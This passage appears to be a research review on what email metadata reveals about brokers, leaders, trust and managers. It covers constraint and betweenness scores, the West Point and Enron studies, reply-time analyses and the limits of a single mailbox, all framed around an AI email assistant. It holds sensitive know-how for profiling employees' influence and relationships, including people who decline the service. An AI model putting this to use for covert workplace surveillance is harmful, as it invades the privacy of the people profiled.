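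c_i = Σ_j (p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj)²

where j runs over i's contacts, q runs over everyone else, and p_ij is the share of i's ties that go to j. The inner sum adds the indirect ties that lead to j through other contacts. Squaring gives extra weight to a contact who accounts for a large share of the total.

Ana has two contacts, so half of her ties go to each. Ben and Carla don't write to each other, so nothing indirect needs adding:

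c = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50

Half of Dev's ties go to Ben and half go to Ema, and a third of Ema's ties go to Ben. Ben's share is therefore 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3. Ema's share is the same, which gives

c = (2/3)² + (2/3)² = 0.89

| Person | Constraint (low means more brokerage) | Betweenness (high means more brokerage) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 2 |
| Ben, Carla | 0.56 | 2.5 |
| Ema, Finn | 0.56 | 4 |
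| Dev, Gita | 0.89 | 0 |

By constraint, Ana is the office's main broker. By betweenness, it is Ema and Finn.

The two measures disagree because constraint depends only on a person's own contacts and the ties around them. Ana's two contacts never write to each other, while two of Ema's three contacts do. The teams' other route, through Ema and Finn, does not affect Ana's constraint, but it lowers her betweenness because it is shorter for most pairs of people in different teams. Without the Ema–Finn line, Ana would have the highest betweenness in the office, but her constraint would still be 0.50.

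Constraint also gives Ben and Ema the same score, because each has two contacts who write to each other and a third who writes to neither. The score doesn't distinguish Ben's third contact, who is his boss, from Ema's, who is her only direct link to the other team.

Calling someone "the broker" means little without stating the measure and the purpose. If Ben and Carla disagree about the budget, the broker is Ana, the only person who deals with both of them. If Dev needs a file from Gita, the brokers are Ema and Finn, because the quickest route runs through them. Two assistants with identical records could therefore name different people without either making a calculation error.

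### Brokers in large companies

In a large company, relatively little mail crosses internal boundaries, so the people who write across them stand out. A 2008 study by Kleinbaum, Stuart and Tushman found that the vast majority of communication stayed within business units and functions, according to the summary in Glenbrook's *Coordination and Communication in Modern, Complex, Multiunit Firms*. The people most likely to write across groups were women, mid- to high-level executives, and staff in management, sales and marketing. In CBS News' *New Research*, Stuart recommends that executives analyse their own server logs to find the people who connect separate parts of the company. An AI assistant with access to email across the organization could do this at any time.

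In a later study, from 2012, Kleinbaum asked how people become brokers. Tuck School of Business' *The Company You Keep* explains that he used the email headers of about 30,000 employees, partly because surveys tend to miss distant ties. He was interested in "organizational misfits", who had moved through several departments of the company, according to Rutgers University–Newark. They had network advantages over colleagues with more conventional careers. Someone's past jobs may therefore help show whether they are a broker, even before anyone looks at their email.

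*The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off* (Aral and Van Alstyne, 2011) examined the content of email within organizations and found that brokers get better information only in some settings. A broker's ties often reach different kinds of people but tend to be weak, so not much passes along each one. Close colleagues write far more, and under some conditions their messages bring more new information over time, even if much of what they write overlaps.

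Brokers can keep two people apart and pass messages between them, or they can introduce them. *How Do Brokers Broker?*, which examines email in a medium-sized company and a second sample, reports that when brokers worked through long-standing ties, they were more likely than people in dense networks to help the two sides exchange information directly. Each successful introduction closes a structural hole, so a broker who makes introductions may look less like a broker in later records.

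### Leadership votes at West Point

Studies of brokers usually measure an opportunity for influence, but *Modeling E-mail Networks and Inferring Leadership Using Self-Exciting Point Processes* (Fox, Short and colleagues, 2016) compared email with what people thought of one another. Its IkeNet data cover about 8,400 emails among 22 officers in the same academic program at the US military academy at West Point, over a year starting in May 2010. Each officer named up to five others as strong team leaders, confident at leading a business or research project, and up to five as strong military leaders, confident at leading soldiers in combat. Since the officers were all in the same program, these votes reflect informal influence more closely than job titles would.

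A self-exciting point process is a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. Here, receiving an email makes an officer more likely to send one soon afterwards. The rate at which officer i sends mail at time t is

λ_i(t) = ν_i μ(t) + θ_i Σ_k ω_i e^(−ω_i (t − r_k))

where the sum covers every message that i received before t, and r_k is the time at which message k arrived. The first term represents conversations that the officer starts. ν_i is their expected number over the year, and μ(t) spreads them over the hours of the day and the days of the week. The second term represents replies. θ_i is the average number of replies per message received, and 1/ω_i is the average time an officer takes to answer. The model estimates from timing alone which messages are probably replies, and a "reply" may go to someone other than the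 original sender.

Fox and colleagues then extended the model to give each pair of officers its own reply rate. An officer's leadership score is the number of colleagues whom the officer answers at more than a certain rate and with whom the officer also starts more than a certain number of conversations.

With one choice of thresholds, the score had a correlation of 0.68 with votes for team leadership, compared with 0.52 for the number of messages sent. Fox and colleagues reported a larger gap for military leadership, with 0.48 for the score and 0.13 for messages sent. The score's advantage held over a wide range of thresholds.

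The score also identified all four of the officers with the most votes for team leadership. Counting sent messages alone identified three of them but missed officer 15, who had the most votes for both kinds of leadership. About 68% of this officer's messages started a conversation, compared with 55% across the network. Officer 9 sent a great many messages and answered in about six minutes, but received few votes.

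These results are promising, but the sample is only 22 people, so a correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.86. Fox and colleagues also tested the score on the same officers they had used to choose it. And the votes may partly depend on the email, since people might more easily think of a colleague who writes to them often.

For Enron, they had no votes, so they used job titles, which they found for 150 of 151 people. This tests formal rank, and the results were much weaker. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of other employees, the best version of the score found 21% of presidents and vice presidents, while the number of messages received found 10%. For directors, no measure did better than chance unless the cut-off wrongly flagged more than 30% of other employees.

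The pattern among Enron's top executives also differed from the one at West Point. The four chief executives in the data started most of their conversations, as officer 15 did, but sent only about 10 replies per 100 messages received, compared with 34 for managers. A program trained on the West Point data to look for responsive people would have missed Enron's most senior ones. Fox and colleagues suggest that the chief executives may have preferred the telephone or received a lot of unimportant mail, and they hesitate to generalize from one troubled company.

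### Does brokerage lead to influence, or follow from it?

Suppose word of Gita's judgement spreads and Ben's team starts to ask her about suppliers too. Her betweenness would rise and her constraint would fall, but only because she already had influence. Researchers who measured brokerage and influence at the end of the year would find that brokers are influential and might conclude that brokerage had made them so.

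Rank can also give someone both contacts across groups and influence. An executive who oversees three departments has to write to all of them, and people listen to executives anyway. The 2008 finding that mid- and high-level executives often write across groups fits this explanation. To find influence that doesn't come from rank, researchers have to control for rank. One survey study in *Knowledge and Networks* controlled for rank, job performance and time at the company. It looked at employees trusted by two colleagues who distrusted each other. This position helped people emerge as informal leaders mainly if they were "high self-monitors", who adapt their behaviour to the situation.

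Data from before and after a change can help separate cause from effect. *License to Broker* (Zhang, Aven and Kleinbaum, 2024) used email metadata, personnel records and monthly sales figures from a large American bank to compare employees who moved to another unit with similar employees who stayed. After changing units, women gained more brokerage than men who did the same, and were more likely to keep in touch with former colleagues.

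Brokerage generally improves women's performance less than men's, but this gap disappeared among people who had moved. Zhang and colleagues argue that a job change gives coworkers an innocent explanation for a woman's unusual contacts. They also review research in which people distrust brokers, share less with them and reject their ideas more often. If that is right, being a visible broker can reduce a person's influence.

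The bank study is better evidence than a single snapshot, but the bank didn't choose at random who would move, and sales are not the same as influence over colleagues. The benefits of brokerage may also change with circumstances. *How Organizational Turbulence Shapes the Broker Vision Advantage* found that in a company going through a merger, access to diverse information no longer led to better career outcomes. Information associated with power and status was more useful.

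The objection matters much more to someone who wants to change the organization than to an assistant that only tries to identify influential people. The assistant can use brokerage as a sign of influence whichever came first, as long as it doesn't just find the managers. If influence attracts contacts, though, the assistant would tend to notice new influence late, because the contacts would come after the reputation. In that case, introducing a junior employee to people in six departments may give the employee a high betweenness score without any influence.

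### Knowledge of the network as a source of power

The studies above examine how influence might come from a person's place in the network. In 1990, David Krackhardt tested whether it also comes from knowing what the network looks like. He asked the employees of a small entrepreneurial firm who went to whom for advice and who was friends with whom, covering their colleagues' relationships as well as their own. He then compared each person's answers with the actual networks.

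Krackhardt found that employees with a more accurate picture of the advice network had a reputation for being more powerful, even after he controlled for their formal rank and their own position in the networks. An accurate picture of the friendship network was not linked to a reputation for power.

One explanation is that this knowledge helps people get things done. If Finn knows that Carla always consults Gita about suppliers, he can talk to Gita before he makes a proposal. *Effects of Network Accuracy on Individuals' Perceived Power* (Kilduff and Krackhardt, 2008) argues that a list of powerful people isn't enough to predict who will support or resist a plan. It also helps to know whether those people act together, which groups they represent and whom each can influence. *Informal Networks* (Krackhardt and Hanson, 1993) had already advised managers to map their employees' relationships.

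The causal objection applies here too. Powerful people may have a more accurate view of the network because more people confide in them. But Labianca (2013) cites work by Casciaro and by Simpson and colleagues in which power was associated with a less accurate view. Perhaps people with little power have to pay closer attention than those at the top. Krackhardt's result comes from one small firm and doesn't settle how power and accuracy are related.

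If Krackhardt is right, a map of the network is valuable in itself, and an email assistant could give one to someone without senior rank or many contacts. But his study looked at advice networks, which message counts don't directly show. The records from Ana's office show that Carla and Gita write to each other often, but not that Carla asks and Gita's answer decides the matter.

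## Whether email traces match the trust people report

Trust is harder to infer from email than rank is, partly because organizations keep no official record of it to check against. Trust can also be one-sided. Carla may rely on Gita's judgement while Gita has little confidence in Carla, and their email might look much the same as if they trusted each other.

People may also avoid email for things they would tell only someone they trust, though some sensitive talk does reach the mailbox. Georgia Tech's *Have You Heard?* (2012) describes a study in which about one in seven Enron emails counted as gossip. But gossip included any message with information about someone who wasn't a recipient, such as an email from Ben telling Ana that Dev is on holiday, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people confided in each other.

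Close colleagues may not need email. In *Email may not reflect the social network*, Grippa and Zilli compared several ways that people working in two buildings and off-site kept in touch. Face-to-face contact and chat were more common among people who shared a location and a project. An assistant that reads only email would miss much of that contact.

### More than one kind of trust

Organizational researchers often distinguish trust in someone's competence from trust that comes from personal closeness. Carla trusts Gita's competence when she asks her about suppliers. Dev relies on a personal bond when he tells Gita about his mistake. Ben may trust Ana's competence without confiding in her.

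A widely used questionnaire from 1995 measures the two kinds of trust, "cognitive" and "affective", separately. *The development and validation of a multidimensional organisational trust measure* retested it and found that it fitted employees' answers rather poorly. Some questions were only weakly related to the others, and many overlapped too much.

There is no standard replacement. Alsaid, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring trust*, compared 46 questionnaires with 626 items between them, covering trust in people, automation and online commerce. Network surveys vary just as much:

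- *Is networking different with doctors working part-time?* asked doctors with which colleagues they would share confidential matters.
- *Supply Chain Partner Communication in a Managed Programme* used the people with whom someone prefers to share ideas as a stand-in for trust.
- *Understanding evidence-informed decision-making* assumed that people who reported a good relationship also trusted each other.
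- *Exploring the Multidimensionality of Trust in Participatory Health Partnerships* had seven questions, one for each of seven dimensions of trust.

The same employee could easily name different people for each of these questions. A claim that email reveals trust is therefore hard to test unless it specifies which question's answer email is supposed to predict.

### Which contacts managers named

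Most studies that compare email with surveys ask about contacts or friends rather than trust. *Human Communication Dynamics in Digital Footsteps* (Wuchty and Uzzi, 2011) used about 1.5 million internal emails sent over roughly six months by the 1,052 managers of a consulting company. The data did not include the emails' text or subject lines. All 31 managers in one regional office also completed a survey. Each could pick up to nine contacts from a list and mark them as professional contacts, friends they saw outside work, or mentors who gave them private professional advice.

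The question about mentors comes closest to measuring trust, but Wuchty and Uzzi combined mentors with professional contacts in their analysis. About 80% of the ties people named were professional in this broad sense, and 20% were friendships.

They tried three ways of scoring how strongly email connects two people. The simplest counts all the emails between them. Another takes the geometric mean of the numbers sent in each direction, which is high only if both people write. The third, normalization, compares each person's emails to the other with what that person sends to their most frequent contact:

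s(i,j) = n_ij / max_k n_ik + n_ji / max_k n_jk

where n_ij is the number of emails from i to j, and max_k n_ik is the largest number that i sends to any one person. A score of 2 means that each is the other's most frequent contact.

Suppose that Dev sends 25 emails to Ben and 20 to Ema. Each of them sends 15 back, but Ben's most frequent contact is Ana, to whom he sends 30, while Ema's is Ben, to whom she sends 20. Dev exchanges more mail with Ben (40 emails) than with Ema (35). Normalization puts Ema slightly ahead:

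- Dev and Ben: 25/25 + 15/30 = 1.50
- Dev and Ema: 20/25 + 15/20 = 1.55

Fifteen emails from Ben are a smaller share of his attention than fifteen from Ema are of hers.

Wuchty and Uzzi measured each method by its AUC, the chance that a random pair with a tie in the survey scores higher than a random pair without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. For each method, they also chose the cut-off that agreed best with the survey.

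| Method | AUC | Survey ties it found | Other pairs it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total volume | 0.867 | 76.7% | 18.2% |
| Reciprocity | 0.867 | 83.6% | 22.7% |
| Normalization | 0.891 | 75.3% | 12.2% |

The results were similar when they set the cut-offs on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The results depend heavily on which cut-off is used. The rule that Tyler and colleagues used at HP Labs required at least 30 messages between two people, with at least five in each direction. It would have found 83.6% of the ties and wrongly flagged 22.9% of other pairs. A much looser rule from another study would have found 97.3% of the ties but wrongly flagged 68.8% of other pairs.

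Even the best method flags many false ties, because most pairs have no tie. The office has 465 possible pairs, and the managers had 4.8 contacts each on average, which comes to about 74 ties. If the error rates apply to all pairs in the office, normalization would flag about 56 real ties and 48 false ones. Just over half of the pairs it flagged would have a real tie, compared with about 16% of pairs picked at random.

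This is good evidence that email can identify people's closer contacts well above chance, at least in an office like this one. Doing so also seems possible without a survey, because the AUC was still between 0.815 and 0.838 when Wuchty and Uzzi set the cut-offs by comparing the real mail with randomly redistributed mail. But each of the three scores is the same for both people in a pair, so none can detect one-way trust.

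*Methods for Inferring Health-Related Social Networks among Coworkers from Online Communication Patterns* used similar methods on a much larger group of employees, and the methods again matched survey ties about equally well. The resulting networks differed considerably in how well they predicted body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. Two networks can therefore match a survey equally well and still contain different relationships. *A comparison of email networks and off-line social networks* (Johnson, Kovács and Vicsek, 2012) made a similar comparison at a medium-sized bank.

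### Do friends reply faster?

Among the managers, friends exchanged less email in total than professional contacts did, and less than people who wrote to each other without either naming the other. This is partly because there were fewer friendships, but it is still a reason for caution about estimating closeness from frequency alone, as *Layered Ego Networks in Email Communication* does.

Reply times looked more useful. Wuchty and Uzzi measured the time between one person's email and the other's next email. They then shuffled the emails' timestamps 100 times to see what average reply times would occur by chance.

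| Relationship | Average reply time | Average with shuffled times |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 6.8 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Professional contacts and mentors | 10.8 hours | 12.2 hours |
| Exchanged email, but no tie in the survey | 49.2 hours | 71.1 hours |

Friends replied fastest, but no faster than expected from the shuffled mail. Professional contacts replied about 11% faster than their shuffled average, and people without a tie about 31% faster than theirs. Wuchty and Uzzi interpret the differences as a sign that closer contacts reply faster. But friends' replies may come quickly mainly because of when and how often they write. Two people who email each other all day will have short gaps between messages even if neither of them hurries.

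The friends' average also depends on only perhaps fifteen pairs. Wuchty and Uzzi found a similar pattern in the email of about 600 business students, although they did not survey these students. They counted two students as friends if they shared an activity, such as a sports team, but no classes, and as professional contacts if they shared classes but no activities.

Wuchty and Uzzi found that adding reply times made little difference to identifying someone's contacts, and helped mainly with telling friends from professional contacts. This gives only limited support to the claim, reported by the news outlet ScienceNow (2011), that reply times could show who was a friend, a colleague or an acquaintance without the survey.

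### Other reasons for a quick reply

Suppose Ben answers Ana within five minutes. He may trust her, but he may also be afraid to keep her waiting, share a deadline with her, or answer all his mail as soon as it arrives. The rest of the records can help test some of these explanations.

| Explanation | What the records would probably show |
|---|---|
| Trust | Ben answers quickly even when nothing is urgent, and often writes to Ana first |
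| Fear | Ben answers Ana faster than he answers his own staff, including in the evenings |
| A shared deadline | The quick replies begin and end with a project |
| An inbox habit | Ben answers everyone about equally fast |

Habit is the easiest to check, because an assistant can compare Ben's replies to Ana with his replies to everyone else. That comparison would have helped with officer 9 at West Point, who replied fast but got few leadership votes. A deadline is also fairly easy to spot if the records cover several months.

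Fear and trust are much harder to separate when one person is the other's boss. An employee who answers a manager in the evening may do so out of trust rather than fear, and one who writes first may be trying to avoid an awkward question. Rowe and colleagues counted quick replies as a sign of rank, while Wuchty and Uzzi associate them with friendship. An assistant can't tell from the timing of Ben's five-minute reply which interpretation is right.

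### When people and their email disagree

The survey can be wrong too. In *Matter Over Mind?* (*Connections*, 2011), Quintane and Kleinbaum compared three months of email with a survey at the central office of a childcare agency in the New York area. The 23 staff who took part could each name up to ten people they had work interactions with. One email from one person to another counted as a tie if it had no more than four recipients.

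The email and survey networks had a correlation of 0.35, or up to 0.50 when the comparison included tie strength. Correlations were similar, from 0.29 to 0.46, in four older studies that compared people's reported contacts with their observed ones. The email network had 168 one-way ties and the survey network had 106. These totals and the correlation imply that about 69 ties appear in both.

People had emailed only about 65% of the colleagues they named in the survey, and they named only about 41% of the colleagues they had emailed. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable because the email network has more ties than the survey network. Even if every survey tie had also appeared in the email network, the correlation would have been about 0.73.

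Rank explains part of the disagreement. Quintane and Kleinbaum divided the staff into four levels. With each step up, the odds that others named a person in the survey roughly doubled, after accounting for other factors, while the email data showed no clear effect of this kind. They conclude that people overstate their ties to high-status colleagues. But a short conversation with a director may matter more to people than a dozen routine emails, in which case the survey measures something real.

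Administrative assistants create the opposite problem. Quintane and Kleinbaum point out that many professionals email their assistants constantly but might not consider the relationship socially significant. The assistants who ranked high in Enron's power trading division could therefore also look like their bosses' closest confidants.

Only 49% of the ties in the survey were mutual, so about half the time, the person someone named didn't name them back. Work contact involves both people, so most of these mismatches are probably omissions or different ideas of what counts as contact. Friends can disagree in the same way. Trust can go one way, so an unreturned answer about it may be correct. The email network was more mutual, at 70%, but Quintane and Kleinbaum note that this may only reflect the etiquette of replying to email.

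Memory adds further errors. *Mobile Phone Data for Inferring Social Network Structure* (2008) explains that people have to notice and remember a contact, understand that the question refers to it, and decide to report it. At the childcare agency, people also reported how they kept in touch with each contact, but counting only the contacts they said they emailed didn't bring the survey any closer to the email records.

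An assistant that disagrees with someone's own account of their relationships may therefore be right about who writes to whom and still be wrong about the relationship. Quintane and Kleinbaum recommend using email to study the flow of information, and surveys to study trust, friendship, advice and influence.

### A study that asked about trust itself

Few studies compare email records with people's answers to a direct question about trust. In *Trust then talk or talk then trust?*, Fitzhugh, Maupin and DeCostanza (2025) followed 83 military staff through a training exercise. The staffs of an American brigade and a British brigade, which didn't normally belong to the same organization, worked under the staff of an American division. Participants sent more than 6,000 emails. Eight times during the exercise, they rated from 0 to 10 how likely the members of each of the three groups were to contribute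 to the mission's success.

This question concerns the competence of groups. Rating all 82 coworkers one by one would have taken too long, so respondents rated groups, and Fitzhugh and colleagues applied each group's rating to all of its members. Someone who gave the British staff a 7 therefore counted as trusting all 16 of them equally.

Fitzhugh and colleagues found that people who reported more trust in a group were more likely to email its members in the next period. This held in at least five of the seven periods they could test, after they accounted for rank, earlier contact and other factors. But people with more email ties to a group reported higher trust in it at the end of the same period in only two of eight periods. An assistant that sees two people start to email each other more often therefore shouldn't assume that their trust is growing.

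The link was also weak. In one typical period, a rating one point higher raised the odds of emailing a member of the group by about 10%. An effect of that size is useful for testing a theory about trust and communication, but it is far too small for anyone to tell whom a person trusts from their email.

Low trust can also produce a lot of email. Fitzhugh and colleagues cite interviews in which managers said they checked and double-checked what they heard from people they didn't trust. In the exercise, higher trust in a group was followed by more frequent email to its members in four of seven periods, but by less frequent email in one. People who generally gave higher ratings also tended to send less email. Frequent messages from Ana to Ben could mean that she values his opinion or that she doesn't believe his progress reports.

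None of this tests who would confide in whom. Someone can trust a group to do its job without wanting to tell any of its members a secret. Wuchty and Uzzi asked about private advice but didn't analyse the answers separately, and Quintane and Kleinbaum asked only about work contact. So a claim from email metadata that Dev would take a mistake to Gita before anyone else has no measured accuracy behind it, and in their case an assistant would have no email to start from.

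## How much a single mailbox shows

A personal assistant usually reads one mailbox, whereas most of the studies described so far used the email of a whole organization, or at least of many people in it. Even the incomplete Enron collection comes from about 150 mailboxes.

A single mailbox shows roughly what network researchers call an ego network. *Analyzing Ego Networks* defines this as one person, everyone that person is connected to, and usually the connections among those contacts. It excludes the contacts' connections to people outside this group.

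### What reaches the owner

A mailbox shows all of its owner's ties, with their direction and timing, unless the owner has deleted messages. It shows ties between other people only if someone copies the owner or forwards them a conversation. For example, when Ben writes to Ema and copies Dev, Dev's mailbox holds a message from Ben to Ema. A forwarded thread usually repeats the names and dates of the earlier messages in its body, so an app that can read only headers would miss them.

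If Ben writes to Ema and a supplier and copies Dev, that doesn't show that Ema and the supplier ever write to each other. A program that connects everyone on the same copy line will therefore record false ties. It can also miss real ones. If Ben and Ema exchange 30 emails in a month and copy Dev on six, Dev's mailbox holds too few to meet the ten-message threshold used for Ana's office. In simulations with Facebook friendships, Almquist found that error rates of 5–20% can seriously distort measures of an ego network.

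Conversations that leave the owner out don't appear in the mailbox. An assistant therefore can't tell two colleagues who never write to each other from two who write every day without copying the owner.

### Ana's office, one mailbox at a time

Suppose, generously, that copy lines reveal every tie among the owner's contacts, and nothing beyond them. Each mailbox in Ana's office then shows the following:

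| Mailbox | Contacts visible | Ties visible, out of nine | Owner's local betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben, Carla | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Ema, Finn | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Dev, Gita | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Local betweenness, also called ego betweenness, is betweenness calculated within one person's ego network. Centrality Zoo's *Egocentric betweenness centrality* describes it as a measure of someone's local role as a broker. In the definition given by *Assessing Centrality Without Knowing Connections* (2020), the score of person a is

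EBC(a) = Σ 1 / m(i,j)

where the sum runs over every pair of a's contacts who have no tie to each other, and m(i,j) is the number of two-step paths between them in the ego network, including the one through a.

Ben's contacts are Ana, Dev and Ema. Dev and Ema write to each other, so that pair adds nothing to Ben's score. Ana can reach Dev and Ema only through Ben, which gives him 2 points. If Ana also wrote to Dev, that pair would add nothing either, and Ana could reach Ema through either Ben or Dev. Ben's score would then fall to half a point.

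Ema has the same local score as Ben, 2, since Ben and Dev both need her to reach Finn. Over the whole network, though, she scores 4 and he scores 2.5. Each of them has one contact outside their own team, and neither mailbox shows that contact's other connections.

Dev's mailbox shows neither Finn nor Finn's tie to Ema. In it, Dev, Ben and Ema each have two ties and a betweenness of zero, so the shape of the network doesn't show that Ben is the boss. Ana's mailbox is also misleading, because it shows her as the only link between Ben and Carla and leaves out the other route between their teams.

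A single mailbox also makes its owner look important. The owner has a tie to every contact, so whenever two contacts lack a tie of their own, one of the shortest paths between them runs through the owner. Other contacts can at best lie on equally short paths. So nobody in the mailbox can have a higher betweenness than its owner, however junior the owner is. An assistant that used Finn's mailbox to rank people by centrality would put Finn at the top.

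A single mailbox can also distort Burt's constraint, even though the measure concerns only a person's immediate surroundings. Constraint depends on how each contact divides their ties, and a mailbox doesn't show all of those ties. From Dev's mailbox, half of Ema's ties appear to go to Ben, when the true share is a third. Dev's constraint comes out at 1.13 instead of 0.89, so he looks even less like a broker than he is.

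### How well local scores match whole-network scores

Peter Marsden compared measures from the two kinds of data in 2002, and Everett and Borgatti studied local betweenness in 2005. *Efficient Top-k Ego-Betweenness Search* (2021) cites earlier work that found local and ordinary betweenness to be highly correlated, and treats the local score as a good approximation of the ordinary one.

*Comparing Egocentric and Sociocentric Centrality Measures in Directed Networks* (An, 2024) reached much the same result using real and simulated networks. Egocentric and sociocentric betweenness were highly correlated in almost all of them. The correlation was weaker and more variable for closeness, which measures how near a person is to everyone else. This makes sense because everyone in an ego network is one step from its owner.

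Local and whole-network scores can be highly correlated and still differ in ways that matter. In Ana's office, the correlation is 0.92, but the local scores don't show that Ema and Finn are the main brokers.

These comparisons also use everyone's local scores. Learning that Ben scores 2 and Dev scores 0 requires access to both mailboxes. An assistant with only Ben's mailbox can calculate Ben's score but has nothing reliable to compare it with. The research supports estimating brokerage from many separate ego networks, not from a single one.

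### Finding the owner's manager

An assistant only has to find one person among its user's contacts to know who can overrule the user, so it may not need a picture of the whole organization.

Diehl, Namata and Getoor (2007), in *Relationship Identification for Social Network Discovery*, tried to identify the managers of 43 Enron employees from their email, using an internal company document to check the answers. For each employee, they kept only contacts with at least five emails in each direction, which left between 2 and 107 contacts. A program trained on the other 42 employees then ranked these contacts by how likely each was to be the employee's manager.

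They measured success by mean reciprocal rank:

MRR = (1/R) Σ 1/r

Here R is the number of manager relationships, and r is the manager's place in the employee's list. A manager in first place adds 1 to the sum, one in second place adds 1/2, and one in tenth place adds 1/10.

| What the program used | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Text, 1,000 selected terms | 0.719 |
| Text, all 19,067 terms | 0.660 |
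| Best single count of messages | 0.613 |
| All traffic statistics | 0.518 |
| Random order | 0.211 |

These averages give only a range for how often the manager came first. A score of 0.613 means the manager came first in between 23% and 61% of cases, and a score of 0.719 means between 44% and 72%. All the learned results are probably a little high, because Diehl and colleagues report the best-performing setting for each.

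The best single count for identifying an employee's manager was the number of emails the employee sent to a candidate's contacts without including the candidate. A manager usually shares many contacts with an employee because both deal with the rest of the team. Colleagues share them too, but an employee writing to the team is more likely to include a colleague than the manager.

The rule is less convincing in a very small team. Dev has only two contacts, Ben and Ema, so the rule selects whichever one he writes to less. In the earlier example he sent 25 emails to Ben and 20 to Ema, so the program would name Ema as his manager.

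Diehl and colleagues had many mailboxes, but much of their method would work with one. They counted seven kinds of message, and only two never reach the employee. Those two are messages sent in either direction between the candidate and a shared contact. The best count uses only mail the employee sent, but it also requires knowing which contacts the employee and candidate share. The text-based programs used only the employee's messages to each contact.

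Text also gave evidence that a person could check. When the manager came first in the list, the ten messages the program ranked highest usually included clear proof, such as a weekly report or a request for a day off. But text did much worse than traffic for a senior legal analyst, who did similar work for several people besides her assigned manager. An assistant with access to her mailbox could easily mistake a frequent internal client for her boss.

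The messages rarely state who manages whom, because the people writing them already know. *Inferring Formal Titles in Organizational Email Archives* gives the example of an email where Susan asks Taffy whether Mark is free the next day. Both know that Taffy is Mark Taylor's secretary, but an outsider who sees only this message doesn't. An assistant new to a mailbox also starts without this kind of knowledge.

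### Random gaps and the gaps in one mailbox

Researchers have extensively studied how missing data affects network measures. They usually take a network they treat as complete, remove or add parts at random, and see how much the measures change.

In *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data* (2006), Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt added and deleted people and ties in randomly generated networks. Accuracy fell smoothly and predictably as the errors increased, and the centrality measures responded very similarly. If real data behaved like this, an assistant could attach a margin of error to its estimates.

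Incomplete data seem to distort centrality rankings more in real networks. Shvydun (2025), in *Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data*, tested 16 measures on 113 networks. When 30% of the links were removed at random, rankings by degree still had an average correlation of at least 0.78 with the original rankings, while most betweenness measures were among the most sensitive. Adding links, to imitate ties missing from the record, also disturbed the betweenness measures most, including local betweenness. Degree is therefore the safer measure when data are incomplete, though it is a weaker indicator of brokerage. About 44% of the networks connect film characters, and most have fewer than 100 members, so the results may not apply to a large company.

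Missing data also matters. In *Effects of missing data in social networks*, Kossinets (2008) studied 16,726 physicists linked by co-authored papers and counted an error of up to 10% as tolerable. The error in the average number of contacts stayed within that limit until about 10% of the physicists or about 14% of the papers were missing.

Losing a paper removes the ties among its authors, except between those who also wrote another paper together. Similarly, if Dev isn't on the weekly email thread about suppliers, his assistant misses the contacts between everyone who is. Kossinets found that losing papers made the physicists look more tightly clustered than they were, because groups remained intact while the links between them disappeared.

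One mailbox is missing a far larger share of ties than most of these incomplete networks. Ben's is missing five of the office's nine. At Microsoft, the median employee's own ties were about one in 150,000 of the company's total. Cc lines would reveal some ties among colleagues, but hardly enough to reduce the missing share to 30%.

The gaps are also systematic. Statisticians call data missing completely at random when the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the data, missing at random when it depends only on things the researcher has recorded, and missing not at random when it depends on the missing information itself. The gaps in one mailbox are of the last kind, because the missing messages are exactly those the owner neither sent nor received. Collecting mail for longer doesn't correct this. A second year of Dev's mail would give a steadier picture of Ben and Ema but might still contain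 nothing about Finn.

The boundary can hide indirect connections too. *Missing data in multiplex networks* (2014) describes two colleagues who seem unconnected within their department but both work with someone in another. Kossinets makes a similar point about criminal investigations, which often begin with a few suspects and follow their contacts. Missing one connection means missing the people it would have led to, who may include the most important ones.

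In *Non-Randomly Sampled Networks*, Hsieh, Ko and colleagues (2018) found that when a network leaves out some groups more than others, the direction of the error depends on who is missing. Martin (2020) found that centrality measures are often more reliable when the missing people belong to the same community than when they are scattered. So even if whole departments are absent from a mailbox, the assistant's picture of the owner's team may still be fairly good.

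### Whose mailbox it is

Mailboxes differed widely among the 43 employees studied by Diehl and colleagues. Even if the copy lines show every tie, someone with two contacts can see at most three, while someone with 107 could see up to 5,778, because the number of possible ties grows roughly with the square of the number of contacts.

A new hire's mailbox shows relatively little. It begins on the first working day, nobody has had a reason to copy its owner on older discussions, and many ties still have too few messages to meet any reasonable threshold. An executive's mailbox may hold years of reports and requests about people in several departments, so an assistant could learn a lot from it about people the executive rarely writes to.

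Rank is an imperfect guide to how much a mailbox shows. In Ana's office, the head's mailbox shows the fewest ties, since she writes only to her two deputies. Rowe and colleagues ranked two Enron administrative assistants just below their boss. The two were in direct contact with nearly all of their division, so an AI assistant with access to one of their mailboxes might see about as much as one with access to the boss's.

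### When one service reads many mailboxes

Every internal email leaves a record with both its sender and its recipient, so a service doesn't need every mailbox to see most of a network. Suppose that it reads a random share p of the mailboxes in an organization. It misses a tie only if both people are outside that share, so the part of the network it can see is

1 − (1 − p)²

An assistant with access to 10% of the mailboxes sees 19% of the ties. With half of the mailboxes it sees 75%, and with 70% it sees 91%. Copy lines would reveal more. Kossinets found the same effect in surveys where some people don't answer but their contacts still name them. The average number of contacts stayed within the 10% error limit with up to about 30% of people not answering, compared with about 10% when people were missing altogether.

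So someone can't stay out of the network by declining the service. If Ana refuses to let an assistant read her mail, both of her ties still appear in Ben's and Carla's mailboxes.

In practice, a company wouldn't choose the mailboxes at random. It might give the assistant to its managers first, or to one department. Suppose a service combines only Ben's and Carla's mailboxes. It would find eight of the nine ties in Ana's office and miss the one between Ema and Finn. As in the earlier example without that tie, Ana would wrongly look like the only link between the teams. Adding either Ema's or Finn's mailbox would complete the network.

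If each assistant reads only its own user's mail and passes nothing on, no assistant can draw on more than one mailbox, even if they all run on the same model. A wider view requires a shared store or index, a memory that carries over from one user to another, or permission for one program to read many mailboxes. Some products do draw on signals from across an organization.

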